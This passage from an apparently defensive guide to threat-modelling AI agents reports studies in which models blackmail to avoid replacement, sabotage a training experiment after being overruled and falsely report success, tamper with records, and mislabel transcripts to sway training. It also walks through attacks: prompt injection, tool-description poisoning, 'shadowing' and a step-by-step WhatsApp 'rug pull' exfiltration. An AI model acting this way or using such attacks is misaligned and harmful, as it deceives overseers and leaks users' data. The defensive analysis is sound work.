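Against AgentDojo's own fixed attacks, success rates had been as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% for MetaSecAlign.

Many of the winning texts were bland. One that got past Protect AI's filter described a company policy requiring anyone who rescheduled a meeting to delete a certain tracking file. A filter strict enough to stop it would also stop a lot of ordinary office writing. The Prompt Sandwiching defence emphasises the user's task, so attackers presented their own task as a step the agent had to complete first.

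These percentages do not give the chance that a particular hostile email will work, because Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with ample computing power and many attempts, and tested only whether a defence would hold. Individual submissions in the human competition failed much more often. With MELON in place, the share that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. With Spotlighting, submissions succeeded more often than without it for four of six models, although that comparison used a single task and participants of uneven skill.

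The competitors nevertheless beat every challenge. On a subset where Nasr and colleagues compared the two approaches, people collectively succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The researchers still recommend filters as one layer of defence because filters stop unsophisticated attacks with little overhead.

### Results for models from 2026

Developers now train models against automated attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injection attempts in an internal test, up from 96.23%. OpenAI dropped two older tests because recent models scored near the maximum on them. It used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, in both the training and the test, so the score may overstate how well the model resists attackers who use different methods.

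Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results for several surfaces, the kinds of environment in which the agent works. The safeguards in the last column are "probes", which check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts. For browser use, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

| Test | Attacks | Success without these safeguards | Success with them |
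|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, 37 scenarios | 1,804 fixed attacks from public competitions | 0.1% after one attempt, 1.0% after 15 | – |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Gray Swan's automated attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 scenarios |
| Coding, same 40 scenarios | A stronger version of that attacker | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |
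| Computer use through the screen, 14 scenarios | The automated attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
| Browser use, 110 scenarios | Attacks developed against an older model, 10 attempts per scenario | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | None |

The two coding rows use the same model and scenarios and differ only in the attacker. Anthropic describes the stronger test as highly permissive, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the scenarios it would face. The browser test, by contrast, used attacks that nobody had adapted to the new safeguards. Even if all 1,100 attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%.

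Later tests soon weakened earlier claims of success. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and a 2.0% attack success rate after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September the benchmark had 670 more attacks, and Anthropic reported a rate of 4.8% for Opus 5, in tests that for the first time allowed requests to pass to an older model. Opus 5 still had no failures in the browser test with safeguards on, but the stronger coding attacker succeeded in all 40 scenarios.

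The surface where an agent is weakest can also change between models. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had resisted every attack in a coding test, while attacks through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Fable 5.1, by contrast, resisted attacks far better on screen than in coding. The tests differ too much to compare directly, but an old result for one surface is a poor guide to where an agent is weak today.

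When a classifier suspects a cybersecurity risk in a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests in the stronger coding test, and every successful attack came through it rather than through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The classifier may have sent the most dangerous requests to Opus 4.8, so these results don't fairly compare the two models. An owner should still list every model that might answer, including those used only when a safeguard is triggered.

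### One success in a hundred

If each hostile item has a probability p of succeeding, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of n hostile items succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1%, this is 63% for 100 hostile items and 95% for 300. At the same p, an agent that reads 5,000 emails a month, 50 of them hostile, has about a 40% chance of at least one successful attack that month.

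Real attempts are not independent. If they were, Opus 5's attack success rate of 0.4% for one attempt would rise to 5.8% after 15. Anthropic reports 4.8%, presumably because some scenarios resist every attack. Across many users, dependence can help the attacker. In Anthropic's example, one email is sent to a thousand inboxes, and text that fools one agent is likely to fool others running the same software.

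Willison considers blocking 99% of attacks "a failing grade" in application security, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually do not know the details of their target and risk detection with each attempt. This argument is reasonable for a custom-built internal agent but weaker for a commercial product, which attackers can set up for themselves and practise on, as Noma did with Agentforce. For either kind of agent, a 1% attack success rate may be tolerable if the agent can only draft a summary, but not if it can send customer records to strangers.

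### Memory as delayed input

In ForcedLeak, the attacker submitted the form once, and the instruction stayed in storage with no effect until an employee asked about that lead. An agent's long-term memory can cause the same delay, but the agent writes the stored text itself.

When an agent saves a summary of a supplier's email, the summary may restate, in the agent's own words, a false bank account number or a standing instruction from the email. A later session recalls the summary without the email, so a filter that looks for suspicious phrases from outsiders treats it as an ordinary internal note. Deleting the email does not delete the summary. If the memory is shared, the summary can also reach users who never dealt with the supplier.

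Retrieval collections carry a similar risk. Schneider cites *PoisonedRAG*, a study presented at USENIX Security 2025, in which planting five documents among millions made attacks succeed more than 90% of the time. That result was for simple "dense" retrievers, which rank passages by meaning alone. Many companies now add keyword search and a second step that reorders the results, which Schneider says weaken the attack but do not eliminate it.

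For the attack to work, the planted document has to enter the collection, rank high enough for the retriever to select it, and influence the answer. Attackers can get a document in through an outside feed, a compromised internal source or an unchecked upload. Even a document without instructions can do harm if the model repeats a false statement from it as fact or passes on a link to a fraudulent site, so separating instructions from data would not stop every attack of this kind. A poisoned answer can also remain in a cache or the conversation history after the document is gone.

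Researchers have studied memory less than immediate injection. Ling, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure LLM Agents*, reviewed 247 papers and found that prompt injection and the hijacking of tool use still dominate, while the corruption of stored state is becoming a central concern. They also found that existing benchmarks underrepresent risks that develop over long periods or through stored information. Anthropic's results, for instance, cover coding, tool use, computer use and browsing, with no separate figure for memory. A low injection rate in those areas is little evidence of how an agent would handle a hostile note that it reads from memory a month later.

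### Questions for the analyst

For perception and memory, an analyst asks:

- Which channels put content into the context, including tool descriptions, screenshots and recalled notes?
- Who first wrote the content in each channel, and could that person be a stranger?
- Does the record of the original writer survive when someone pastes, stores or summarises the text?
- Which tasks require the agent to follow steps written by outsiders, and which actions may those steps include?
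- Who last attacked the filters and the model with knowledge of how they work, on which surface, and with how many attempts?
- Which other models may answer in place of the main one?
- What can the agent save to memory, and which users and sessions will read it?
- If a source turns out to be hostile, can the owner find and delete every note and cached answer derived from it?

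## How can planning go wrong?

During planning, the model interprets the goal and chooses steps, tools and arguments. Hostile text in the context usually causes harm at this stage, by replacing the goal or steering the choice of tool. Planning can also fail without an attacker, when small errors build up over a long task or the model picks a bad step. A control that stops one of these failures may not stop the others.

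### A planted instruction replaces the goal

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) models the threats to OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. In the imagined deployment, a developer who runs an online booking platform gives OpenClaw a shell, a web browser, email and access to the live database. The developer asks the agent to research something on the web. One page contains an instruction to run a query that pairs every booking in the database with every other booking. With 100,000 bookings, the query would produce 10 billion rows. Running it uses up the database's processing power and connections, and the platform goes down for every customer.

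The agent has permission to run queries and this query is valid, so an ordinary permission check lets it through. The query is suspicious because web research does not require a database query. A monitor needs a record of the developer's request to detect this.

OWASP also describes a slower attack, in which someone adds small, reasonable-looking sub-goals one at a time until the agent is working towards a different goal. A monitor that compares each step only with the previous one would miss this drift, so it has to compare each step with the original request.

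### Hostile text steers the choice of tool

An attacker can change which tool an agent uses without changing the user's goal. When an agent has thousands of tools, their descriptions do not all fit in the context, so a retriever picks the few that best match the request and the model chooses among them. According to *ToolTweak* (2025), the model usually bases this choice on the text that each tool's supplier wrote for it.

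*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025; NDSS security conference, 2026) presents an attack called ToolHijacker. The attacker publishes a single tool whose description has two parts. The first resembles likely user requests, so that the retriever returns the tool, and the second leads the model to choose it.

The attacker cannot see the target's model, retriever or other tools, so they develop the text on a substitute system with five sample requests and a set of made-up tools. An attacking model writes variants of the persuasive part of the text, and a substitute model chooses a tool. The variants that most often get the attacker's tool chosen become the basis for the next round.

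Shi and colleagues tested the attack on eight models, using two tool collections, seven tasks for each collection and 100 wordings of each task. GPT-4o chose the attacker's tool 96.4% of the time when the collection held 199 legitimate tools and 85.1% of the time when it held 9,650. Across all eight models and both collections, success ranged from 77.6% to 99.7%. A description that simply ordered GPT-4o to output the tool's name succeeded only 4.1% of the time on the smaller collection. On one task, the full description succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 63% for the persuasive part alone and 5% for the part aimed at the retriever alone.

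The attack succeeded 99.7% of the time against StruQ, one of the defences Nasr and colleagues broke. A filter for improbable wording missed 85.7% of the malicious descriptions.

These models are now old, and the test told them to choose exactly one tool. It measured only that choice, not any harm that followed. The attacker still has to get the tool into the collection, so an owner who approves every tool and every change to its description removes much of the opportunity. A monitor that looks only for a changed goal is little help, because the attacker's tool may well do what the user asked, such as report the weather.

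### Small errors accumulate

Suppose the developer asks why a customer is getting errors, and the agent mistakenly looks up another customer with a similar name. It finds an expired card, notes this as the cause, writes to the customer about payment and suspends the account. Every step after the lookup follows sensibly from the agent's notes. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes how an early mistake changes the state from which the agent makes its later decisions, which then reinforce the mistake.

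If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and nothing corrects an error, the chance that all n steps succeed is p^n. At 99% per step, this chance is 37% for 100 steps and 14% for 196 steps.

Real agents depart from this formula in both directions. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes are in the context. Asking the model to check its work did not fully solve the problem. Showing it only the most recent turns helped considerably, but this suits only tasks in which the older turns no longer matter, and an agent's older turns may include limits the user set.

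*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) reports a 196-step run in which a model worked through MD5, a checksum algorithm, using tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. The experiment made the arithmetic reliable by repeating basic operations and comparing the answers. Long tasks can therefore succeed, but every step of MD5 has an exact right answer. Repetition helps less when an agent has misunderstood which customer the developer meant, because it may make the same mistake each time.

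### A mistaken update with no attacker

Van hamme and colleagues give an example in which a single wrong step is enough. The developer asks for the cancellation of every unpaid booking that is more than 90 days old. The agent writes this command for the database:

```
UPDATE bookings SET status = 'cancelled'
WHERE created_at < now() - interval '90 days'
```

The command is valid, but it lacks the condition `payment_status = 'unpaid'`, so it cancels every booking older than 90 days, including those customers have paid for. The platform's other programs then act on the altered records. Customers receive cancellation notices, the payment program tries to refund completed transactions, and the revenue dashboard shows the wrong figures.

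This damage occurs only if the model writes a wrong command and the database carries it out. Filters for hostile text prevent neither, because there is no hostile text. Sandboxing the shell does not help, since the agent needs to reach the database to do its job.

Van hamme and colleagues suggest giving the agent a read-only database account, which prevents the damage but also prevents the agent from cancelling anything. Alternatively, they suggest holding each change open until a person confirms it. A busy developer could overlook the missing condition just as the model did, so the confirmation screen should show the effect as well as the command, for example "This will cancel 9,800 paid bookings."

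### The model chooses a harmful means

A model can also understand its task and pursue it by harmful means. In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers for what it calls agentic misalignment, as Nolan reported in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (2025). In one scenario, an agent with access to its fictional employer's email learned that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The scenario left it no real options except to accept replacement or threaten to expose the affair.

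Without any planted instruction to do so, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme scenario, where the models could cancel an emergency alert, most took actions that would have led to an executive's death, again without a planted instruction.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) attributes the behaviour of the Claude 4 models mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all of their safety training was chat without tools. The researchers think that in the unfamiliar setting, the models fell back on how AI systems behave in their pretraining text, including science fiction. Misbehaviour was more common when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

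Claude Sonnet 4's average rate across three such tests fell only from 22% to 15% after training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations. It fell to about 3% when the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised users about their own dilemmas, worked equally well and improved behaviour more broadly.

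Later models do far better on the original scenarios, but the improvement is hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios resembling the test and almost never blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail scenario and one about corporate espionage, and the models refused or ran out of space while refusing. It concludes that a real test needs harder, less widely known scenarios.

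In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) wrote such scenarios and deliberately searched for failures. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent and objected to a training experiment on welfare grounds. After its managers overruled it, the agent put a file of zeros where the training program would look first, so the experiment ran but had no effect. It then reported success. In 20 runs, Gemini intervened without permission 19 times and hid the intervention 11 times. Most of the 11 other models sometimes stopped or altered the work without permission and told the team. Only Kimi K2.6 among them hid an intervention, and it did so once.

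In another scenario, a company founder wanted to conceal a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in none. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results, because 20 runs is a small sample and the researchers had tuned the scenarios against particular models.

### Were the scenarios too contrived?

Anthropic's researchers conceded in 2025 that they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, while real deployments usually offer other options. They called the emergency-alert scenario "extremely contrived". These artificial conditions are a good reason not to read 96% as the chance that an office assistant will blackmail someone.

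There is still reason to include the threat in a model, because the experiment shows what an agent may do when its goal conflicts with its owner's decision, it holds damaging information and it can act without approval. An analyst can check a real deployment for each of these conditions. The booking agent already meets two of them, since it reads the developer's email and can send messages.

Artificial scenarios can also make a model look safer than it is, because the model may recognise the test. Lynch and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representation of being tested. The model's rate of blackmail in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%.

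Agents have since acted against people's wishes outside such simulations. After a volunteer maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib rejected an OpenClaw agent's code, the agent published a personal attack to pressure him into changing his mind. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments. These incidents do not show how often agents resort to blackmail, but they make it hard to dismiss agents acting against people's wishes as an artefact of the laboratory.

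### Is the model's written reasoning good evidence?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini wrote that cancelling the job would alert the team and that it should "intervene subtly". Lynch and colleagues are cautious about treating such text as evidence of intent because it may not reflect what produced the action.

One experiment tested whether a model's stated motive affected its behaviour. A model acting as a judge had to label transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction, so "non-compliant" was always the correct label. In one version, the judge was told that developers would use transcripts with that label to train future models not to refuse. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls, and its reasoning sometimes cited this consequence. When the instructions reversed the consequence, so that "compliant"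 transcripts would serve as the bad examples, its error rate fell to 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. The transcripts were the same in both versions, so the consequence did influence the labels. This comparison is much stronger evidence of the motive than the written reasoning alone.

Harmless-looking reasoning is poor evidence that an agent's choice is harmless. In one run, GPT-5.5 helped the founder conceal the payment without writing anything about fraud, although it recognised the problem in other runs of the same scenario. A written plan to deceive is still reason enough to stop an agent and investigate.

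An agent's report on its own work has the same weakness. Gemini's summary of the sabotaged experiment described a successful run, even though the file of zeros was on the disk. Investigators therefore need logs that the agent cannot edit.

### Writing down limits for a component that varies

For ordinary software, an analyst can often state the correct output for each input. A model may take different steps each time it receives the same request, so the analyst instead writes limits that every run must respect. For the booking agent, they might look like this:

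| What to write down | Entry for the booking agent | Evidence of a departure |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted goals | Answer support emails; report on bookings; change bookings at the developer's request | A tool call that serves no current request |
| Forbidden sequences | Reading customers' records and then sending data to an outsider; changing bookings before the developer has seen the effect | Log entries showing both actions in that order, or a change without a confirmation |
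| Points where the plan is fixed | Before the agent opens a web page or a customer's attachment | A step that was not in the plan |

The table lists sequences because, as Chu points out, actions that are each authorised can cause harm in combination. The analyst should describe a sequence by its effect rather than by a particular tool or command. In different runs, Gemini sabotaged the experiment by planting a file, editing the configuration or rewriting the code, so a rule against one method would have missed the others.

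Ordinary code can enforce some of these limits, such as a required confirmation. Deciding whether a step serves the request takes judgement, and OWASP suggests having a second model flag significant departures from the goal. The labelling experiment shows that such a checker can have its own preferences. A stricter definition of "non-compliant" cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels from 85.6% to 6.7%, but most of its other responses then contained no valid label.

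### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted content

Van hamme and colleagues recommend separate models for planning and execution. The planner reads only the user's request and the descriptions of approved tools, and writes the list of steps. The executor then reads emails and web pages but cannot add steps. CaMeL, a system that also tracks where data came from, uses a similar separation. With a fixed plan of "search the web, read three pages, write a summary", the hostile page in the booking example could distort the summary but not start a database query.

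Locking the plan doesn't prevent every failure. If the plan is to pay an invoice, a forged invoice can still change the account number. A malicious tool description can influence the planner before it writes the plan, so tool descriptions also count as untrusted content. And if the planner writes a mistaken database update into the plan, locking the plan preserves the mistake.

Fixing the plan in advance makes an agent less flexible. An agent investigating a failed software build cannot know what to do next until it has read the log, and an agent setting up a project has to follow a README it has not yet seen. A completely fixed plan turns the agent back into what Anthropic calls a workflow. The planner can prepare branches only for findings it expects.

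A compromise lets the agent change its plan after reading outside text, but requires the user's approval for any new step that sends data or changes a record. The build agent could then open more logs without asking, but would need approval before altering the code. If a task required many such steps, the agent would ask often, and the user would lose much of the benefit of delegating it.

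## How can permitted tools do harm?

An agent can do harm with tools that its owner has approved and that work correctly, because a tool's effect depends on its arguments and on the calls before and after it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send the external auditor only summary totals. A hostile note from a supplier leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks permission to email the file to the auditor. The user has allowed the email tool, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that it breaks the user's restriction.

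### An inventory by effect

An analyst can start by listing what each tool actually does, regardless of its name. The table covers five tools of the booking developer's agent, assuming the developer has since added WhatsApp and a fact-of-the-day tool.

| Tool | What it reads | What it changes | Can the owner undo it? | Who supplies it | Where its output goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database query | Customers' records | Bookings | From a backup, except for notices already sent | The developer | The context |
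| Shell | Any file the developer's account can open | Any file that account can alter | Only if a copy exists | The authors of every program it runs | The context, files and the network |
| Web browser | Web pages | Whatever a submitted form changes | Rarely | A browser company | The context; each site also receives the addresses and forms sent to it |
| WhatsApp: send message | The message and any attachment | The recipient's chat | Not once someone has read it | An open-source project | The recipient |
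| Fact of the day | Nothing | Nothing | – | A stranger's server | The context |

Owners tend to find out too late which changes they can undo. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of programming agents misusing files. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% involved permanent loss of some or all of the data, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. People are more likely to report serious damage than minor problems, so these percentages don't apply to agents in general. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

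MCP has labels for part of this inventory. A server can mark a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or "open-world", meaning that it deals with outside parties. Clients should assume the worst about an unmarked tool (Model Context Protocol, 2026). But the supplier writes the marks, so a malicious server can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files. There is also no mark for whether a tool reads private data, though as of March 2026 several proposals would add one.

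The five rows permit 3,125 (5⁵) different sequences of five calls, not counting variations in their arguments. The Model Context Protocol maintainers give the example of an email search tool, whose safety depends on what else the agent can do. An analyst therefore has to consider the rows together. The database's output goes into the context, and the model can copy anything there into a WhatsApp message. If a web page supplies hostile text, the agent has the combination that Willison recognised in EchoLeak.

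### Hostile text becomes an argument

The model writes a tool's arguments using everything in the context, so a stranger's words can end up in them. Suppose a tool lists a folder by pasting its name after the command `ls`. If hostile text leads the model to give the name as `logs; cat secrets.txt`, the shell runs two commands and prints the secrets. Programmers can prevent this by passing the name separately from the command, as they do with values in SQL queries. Dehghantanha cites a study that found 19 flaws in 11 frameworks through which attackers could run code, and recommends treating the model as an untrusted code generator whose output needs checking before it runs.

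Agents also cause accidents when they handle tool arguments carelessly. In one report collected by Zhong and colleagues, an agent tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the shell expands `~` to the path of that directory.

A tool may also accept far more inputs than its job requires. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-46555*, an entry in the catalogue of Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes a WhatsApp MCP server whose sending function accepted the path of any file the user could read. A caller could make it send the user's private keys as an attachment. The function required no authentication, and the entry lists other MCP servers on the same computer as possible callers. OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10. Version 0.2.1 of the server fixed it.

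Checking the format of a tool's arguments does not help if the attacker supplies well-formed ones. A thief's phone number passes the same check as a colleague's, and the tool has no record of whom the user meant.

### Generated code and borrowed code

A shell can do the work of most other tools, so restricting those tools does little if the agent also has a shell. If a rule stops an agent from opening a file with its file-reading tool, the agent can print the same file with `cat`. Zhong and colleagues found this loophole in 77 of their 290 reports. Filters that look for forbidden commands do not close it, because a filter that blocks `rm` must also block `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove` and many other ways to delete a file.

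Harmful code may also come from someone other than the model. When an agent runs `cargo build` to compile a program, the build can run scripts from the project's dependencies. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, one such script reads the user's private key and alters the shell's configuration, although the agent ran the command that the task called for.

### Outbound channels that nobody listed

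An outbound channel is any route by which data can leave the system. The image address in EchoLeak was one, though it would not normally be listed as a tool. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* describes another, in a Slack server for MCP that Anthropic no longer maintains. Data can leak through this server even if the agent may post only in a single private Slack channel. When a message contains a link, Slack fetches the page to show a preview, and the request sends the site's owner the full web address, including any data the agent has put in it.

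Schneider adds that a secret passed as an argument may end up in a log that other people can read. The July 2026 version of MCP introduced a similar way for secrets to leak, described in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026). A server can have chosen arguments copied into the headers of web requests, where proxies along the way can read them. The specification advises developers not to mark passwords or personal data for copying.

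A lookup tool run by a third party also sends data out, because the third party receives every argument the agent passes to it. To find these routes, the analyst identifies which software next handles each piece of text the agent writes, and checks whether that software fetches, stores or forwards anything.

### Tools as a supply chain

Adding someone else's tool is like adding a software library, except that the supplier's description of the tool becomes part of the system along with the code. The application puts this description into the model's context when it fetches the server's list of tools, so the supplier can influence the model even if the agent never calls the tool.

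Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) demonstrated this on Cursor, a programming agent. The researchers, whose company sells security software for agents, wrote a tool that added two numbers and took an extra argument called `sidenote`. According to its description, the tool would fail unless the agent read a configuration file and the user's private key and passed their contents as `sidenote`. Cursor did so, and its confirmation dialog did not show the key.

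In a second test, the adding tool's description claimed that all emails had to go to a particular address. Cursor then sent the user's emails to the attacker through another supplier's trustworthy email tool, even when the user had named a different recipient. Invariant Labs calls this "shadowing". Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes a related attack, in which a tool's description makes the model forward the whole conversation once the user types a phrase such as "thank you".

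These descriptions are crude, but Schneider gives one that looks legitimate. In it, a tool that checks for outdated packages supposedly needs the project's secret files for an "audit log" to satisfy a compliance standard.

### The WhatsApp demonstration

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), published on 7 April, combined shadowing with a description that changes after approval, known as a "rug pull". The attack runs as follows:

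1. The user connects an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and to the attacker's server, which offers a fact of the day. The description is harmless, and the user approves the tool.
2. The second time the attacker's server starts, it supplies a new description. This claims that WhatsApp messages must go through a "proxy" number and must include the results of any earlier request for the user's chats. The application does not tell the user that the description has changed.
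3. The user asks the agent to send someone a message. The agent replaces the recipient with the attacker's number and adds the chat history after a long run of spaces.
4. The confirmation dialog shows an unfamiliar number and the word "Hi". The history is off the screen to the right, and the dialog hides its scrollbar.
5. The user approves, and the trusted WhatsApp tool sends the history to the attacker.

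The tool with the fewest entries in its inventory row caused the leak, even though the agent never called it. Isolating the attacker's server would not have prevented this, because the server only supplied text. The attack could leak only chats that were already in the context. Invariant Labs reported a working demonstration but no success rate.

Two days later the researchers added a version of the attack with no malicious server. They sent the target a WhatsApp message that imitated the end of a message record and then gave similar instructions. The agent leaked the user's contacts. This was slightly harder than the attack with a malicious server. Invariant Labs suggests that training may lead models to give tool results less weight than tool descriptions.

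### What MCP and its clients have changed

Model Context Protocol (2024), the first version of the protocol, says that a person "SHOULD" always be able to refuse a tool call, and the July 2026 version has the same wording. In technical standards, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation, not a requirement. A server may change its tools over time. It should announce the change, but only clients that have asked for such notices receive them, and the specification's rules for tools do not require new approval.

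Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists one relevant restriction, which is that a server may no longer offer different tools on different connections. This makes it harder for a server that follows the rules to single out a victim, but an attacker can ignore it. The list includes neither pinning nor signing of tool descriptions. The release made more progress with the visual interfaces that servers can now supply, which hosts can review before anything runs, according to Model Context Protocol (2026).

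Applications vary a good deal in how well they resist poisoned tool descriptions. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests from November 2025 of four kinds of poisoned description on seven applications. It rates 16 of the 28 combinations safe, 7 partly safe and 5 unsafe. Cursor failed all four tests. Five applications did not check descriptions when registering a tool, and the other two checked them only partially. Seven months after the WhatsApp demonstration, users still had to scroll sideways in Claude Desktop's dialog to see long values.

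Huang and colleagues conclude that the application matters more than the model. Their test cannot establish this, because Cursor used several models while most of the other applications used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and many of the safe results came from the model refusing. An owner who relies on such refusals should repeat the test whenever the model changes.

### Allow-lists, pinned descriptions and sandboxes

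An allow-list names the tools, commands or recipients that an agent may use without asking. It works well when each entry is narrow, such as a single lookup in an internal database, but people write broad entries to avoid interruptions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of the active command-line users of Claude Code, its programming agent, had written their own rule for shell commands. Many of those rules allowed any Python or Node program, which in effect let the agent do anything.

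Pinning stops a description from changing unnoticed. The application stores a hash, a short fingerprint of the approved text, and blocks the tool if the fingerprint no longer matches. This would have stopped the changed description in the WhatsApp demonstration. Ordinary updates also change descriptions, so trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* recommends asking for approval again if the version number has also changed, and raising an alarm if it hasn't. An attacker can raise the version number too, so somebody has to read the new text. Pinning doesn't help if the description was already malicious when the owner approved it, or if a remote supplier changes the code but not the description.

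Sandboxes do not depend on the model's judgement, but Zhong and colleagues found that sandboxes often block legitimate work, such as test suites and builds. The application then offers to run the blocked command outside the sandbox, and after enough of these offers people turn the sandbox off. Even inside a sandbox, an agent can delete the project it is working on. A sandbox also cannot stop a WhatsApp tool from messaging the wrong person if the owner installed the tool to send messages.

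Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's file changes until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. This makes many writes reversible, but no file system can undo sending a secret off the machine.

### Human approval

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this alone does not prove carelessness, because most of those commands are probably harmless.

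In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and swapped one prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught six that the check missed, so using both would have raised the total only to 89.6%.

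Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default. The testers also had none of their own projects at risk, which may have made them less careful. The fall over the session is harder to attribute to either factor. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

An attentive reviewer can also fail because information is missing. The WhatsApp dialog hid part of the message, and a prompt for `cargo build` would include nothing about the private key. In the invoice example, the reviewer did not know how the agent had made the file. Hossain and colleagues tested how such information affects reviewers' judgments. Each of 80 volunteers judged six legitimate and six unsafe requests on one of four screens.

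| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

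Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Stating the consequence seemed to help further, but after statistical adjustment the difference from the plain log was 7.9 percentage points, with an interval that includes zero. Half the requests were unsafe, far more than users would normally see, so the volunteers had good reason to stay alert. They still approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests on the best screen.

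People took about twice as long to judge the better screens as the basic one, which would be hard to sustain over hundreds of prompts a day. It makes more sense to ask for approval less often and show more each time, but current products tend to do the opposite. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that the most informative displays appear with the rarest kinds of approval, while command-by-command prompts dominate daily use. People seem to examine larger decisions more closely. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans, though often this may be because they dislike the approach, not because they see a danger.

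### Questions to ask of each tool

- What can the tool read, and what can it change, with the broadest arguments it accepts?
- If the call is a mistake, can the owner reverse it, and how soon would anyone notice?
- Which arguments could contain a stranger's words, and does the tool's code ever treat an argument as a command or a file path?
- Can the tool run code, including code from a project's dependencies?
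- Who receives the arguments and the output, and does any software along the way fetch links, load images or keep logs?
- Who wrote the description, who has read it in full, and what happens when it changes?
- Which other tools are available in the same session, and could this tool's description alter how the agent uses them?
- Which calls need a person's approval, how many will that person see in a day, and does the screen show the whole argument, the effect and the source of the data?

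## Whom does the agent trust, and whose authority does it use?

The attacker in the WhatsApp demonstration had no access to the user's chats and used the agent's access instead. An inventory of tools shows what each call can do, but to judge whether a call should happen, an analyst also needs to know who asked for it and whose permissions it uses. An agent's authority is the set of actions that its credentials and permissions allow, and it is often wider than the authority of the person giving the instructions.

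### Authority analysis step by step

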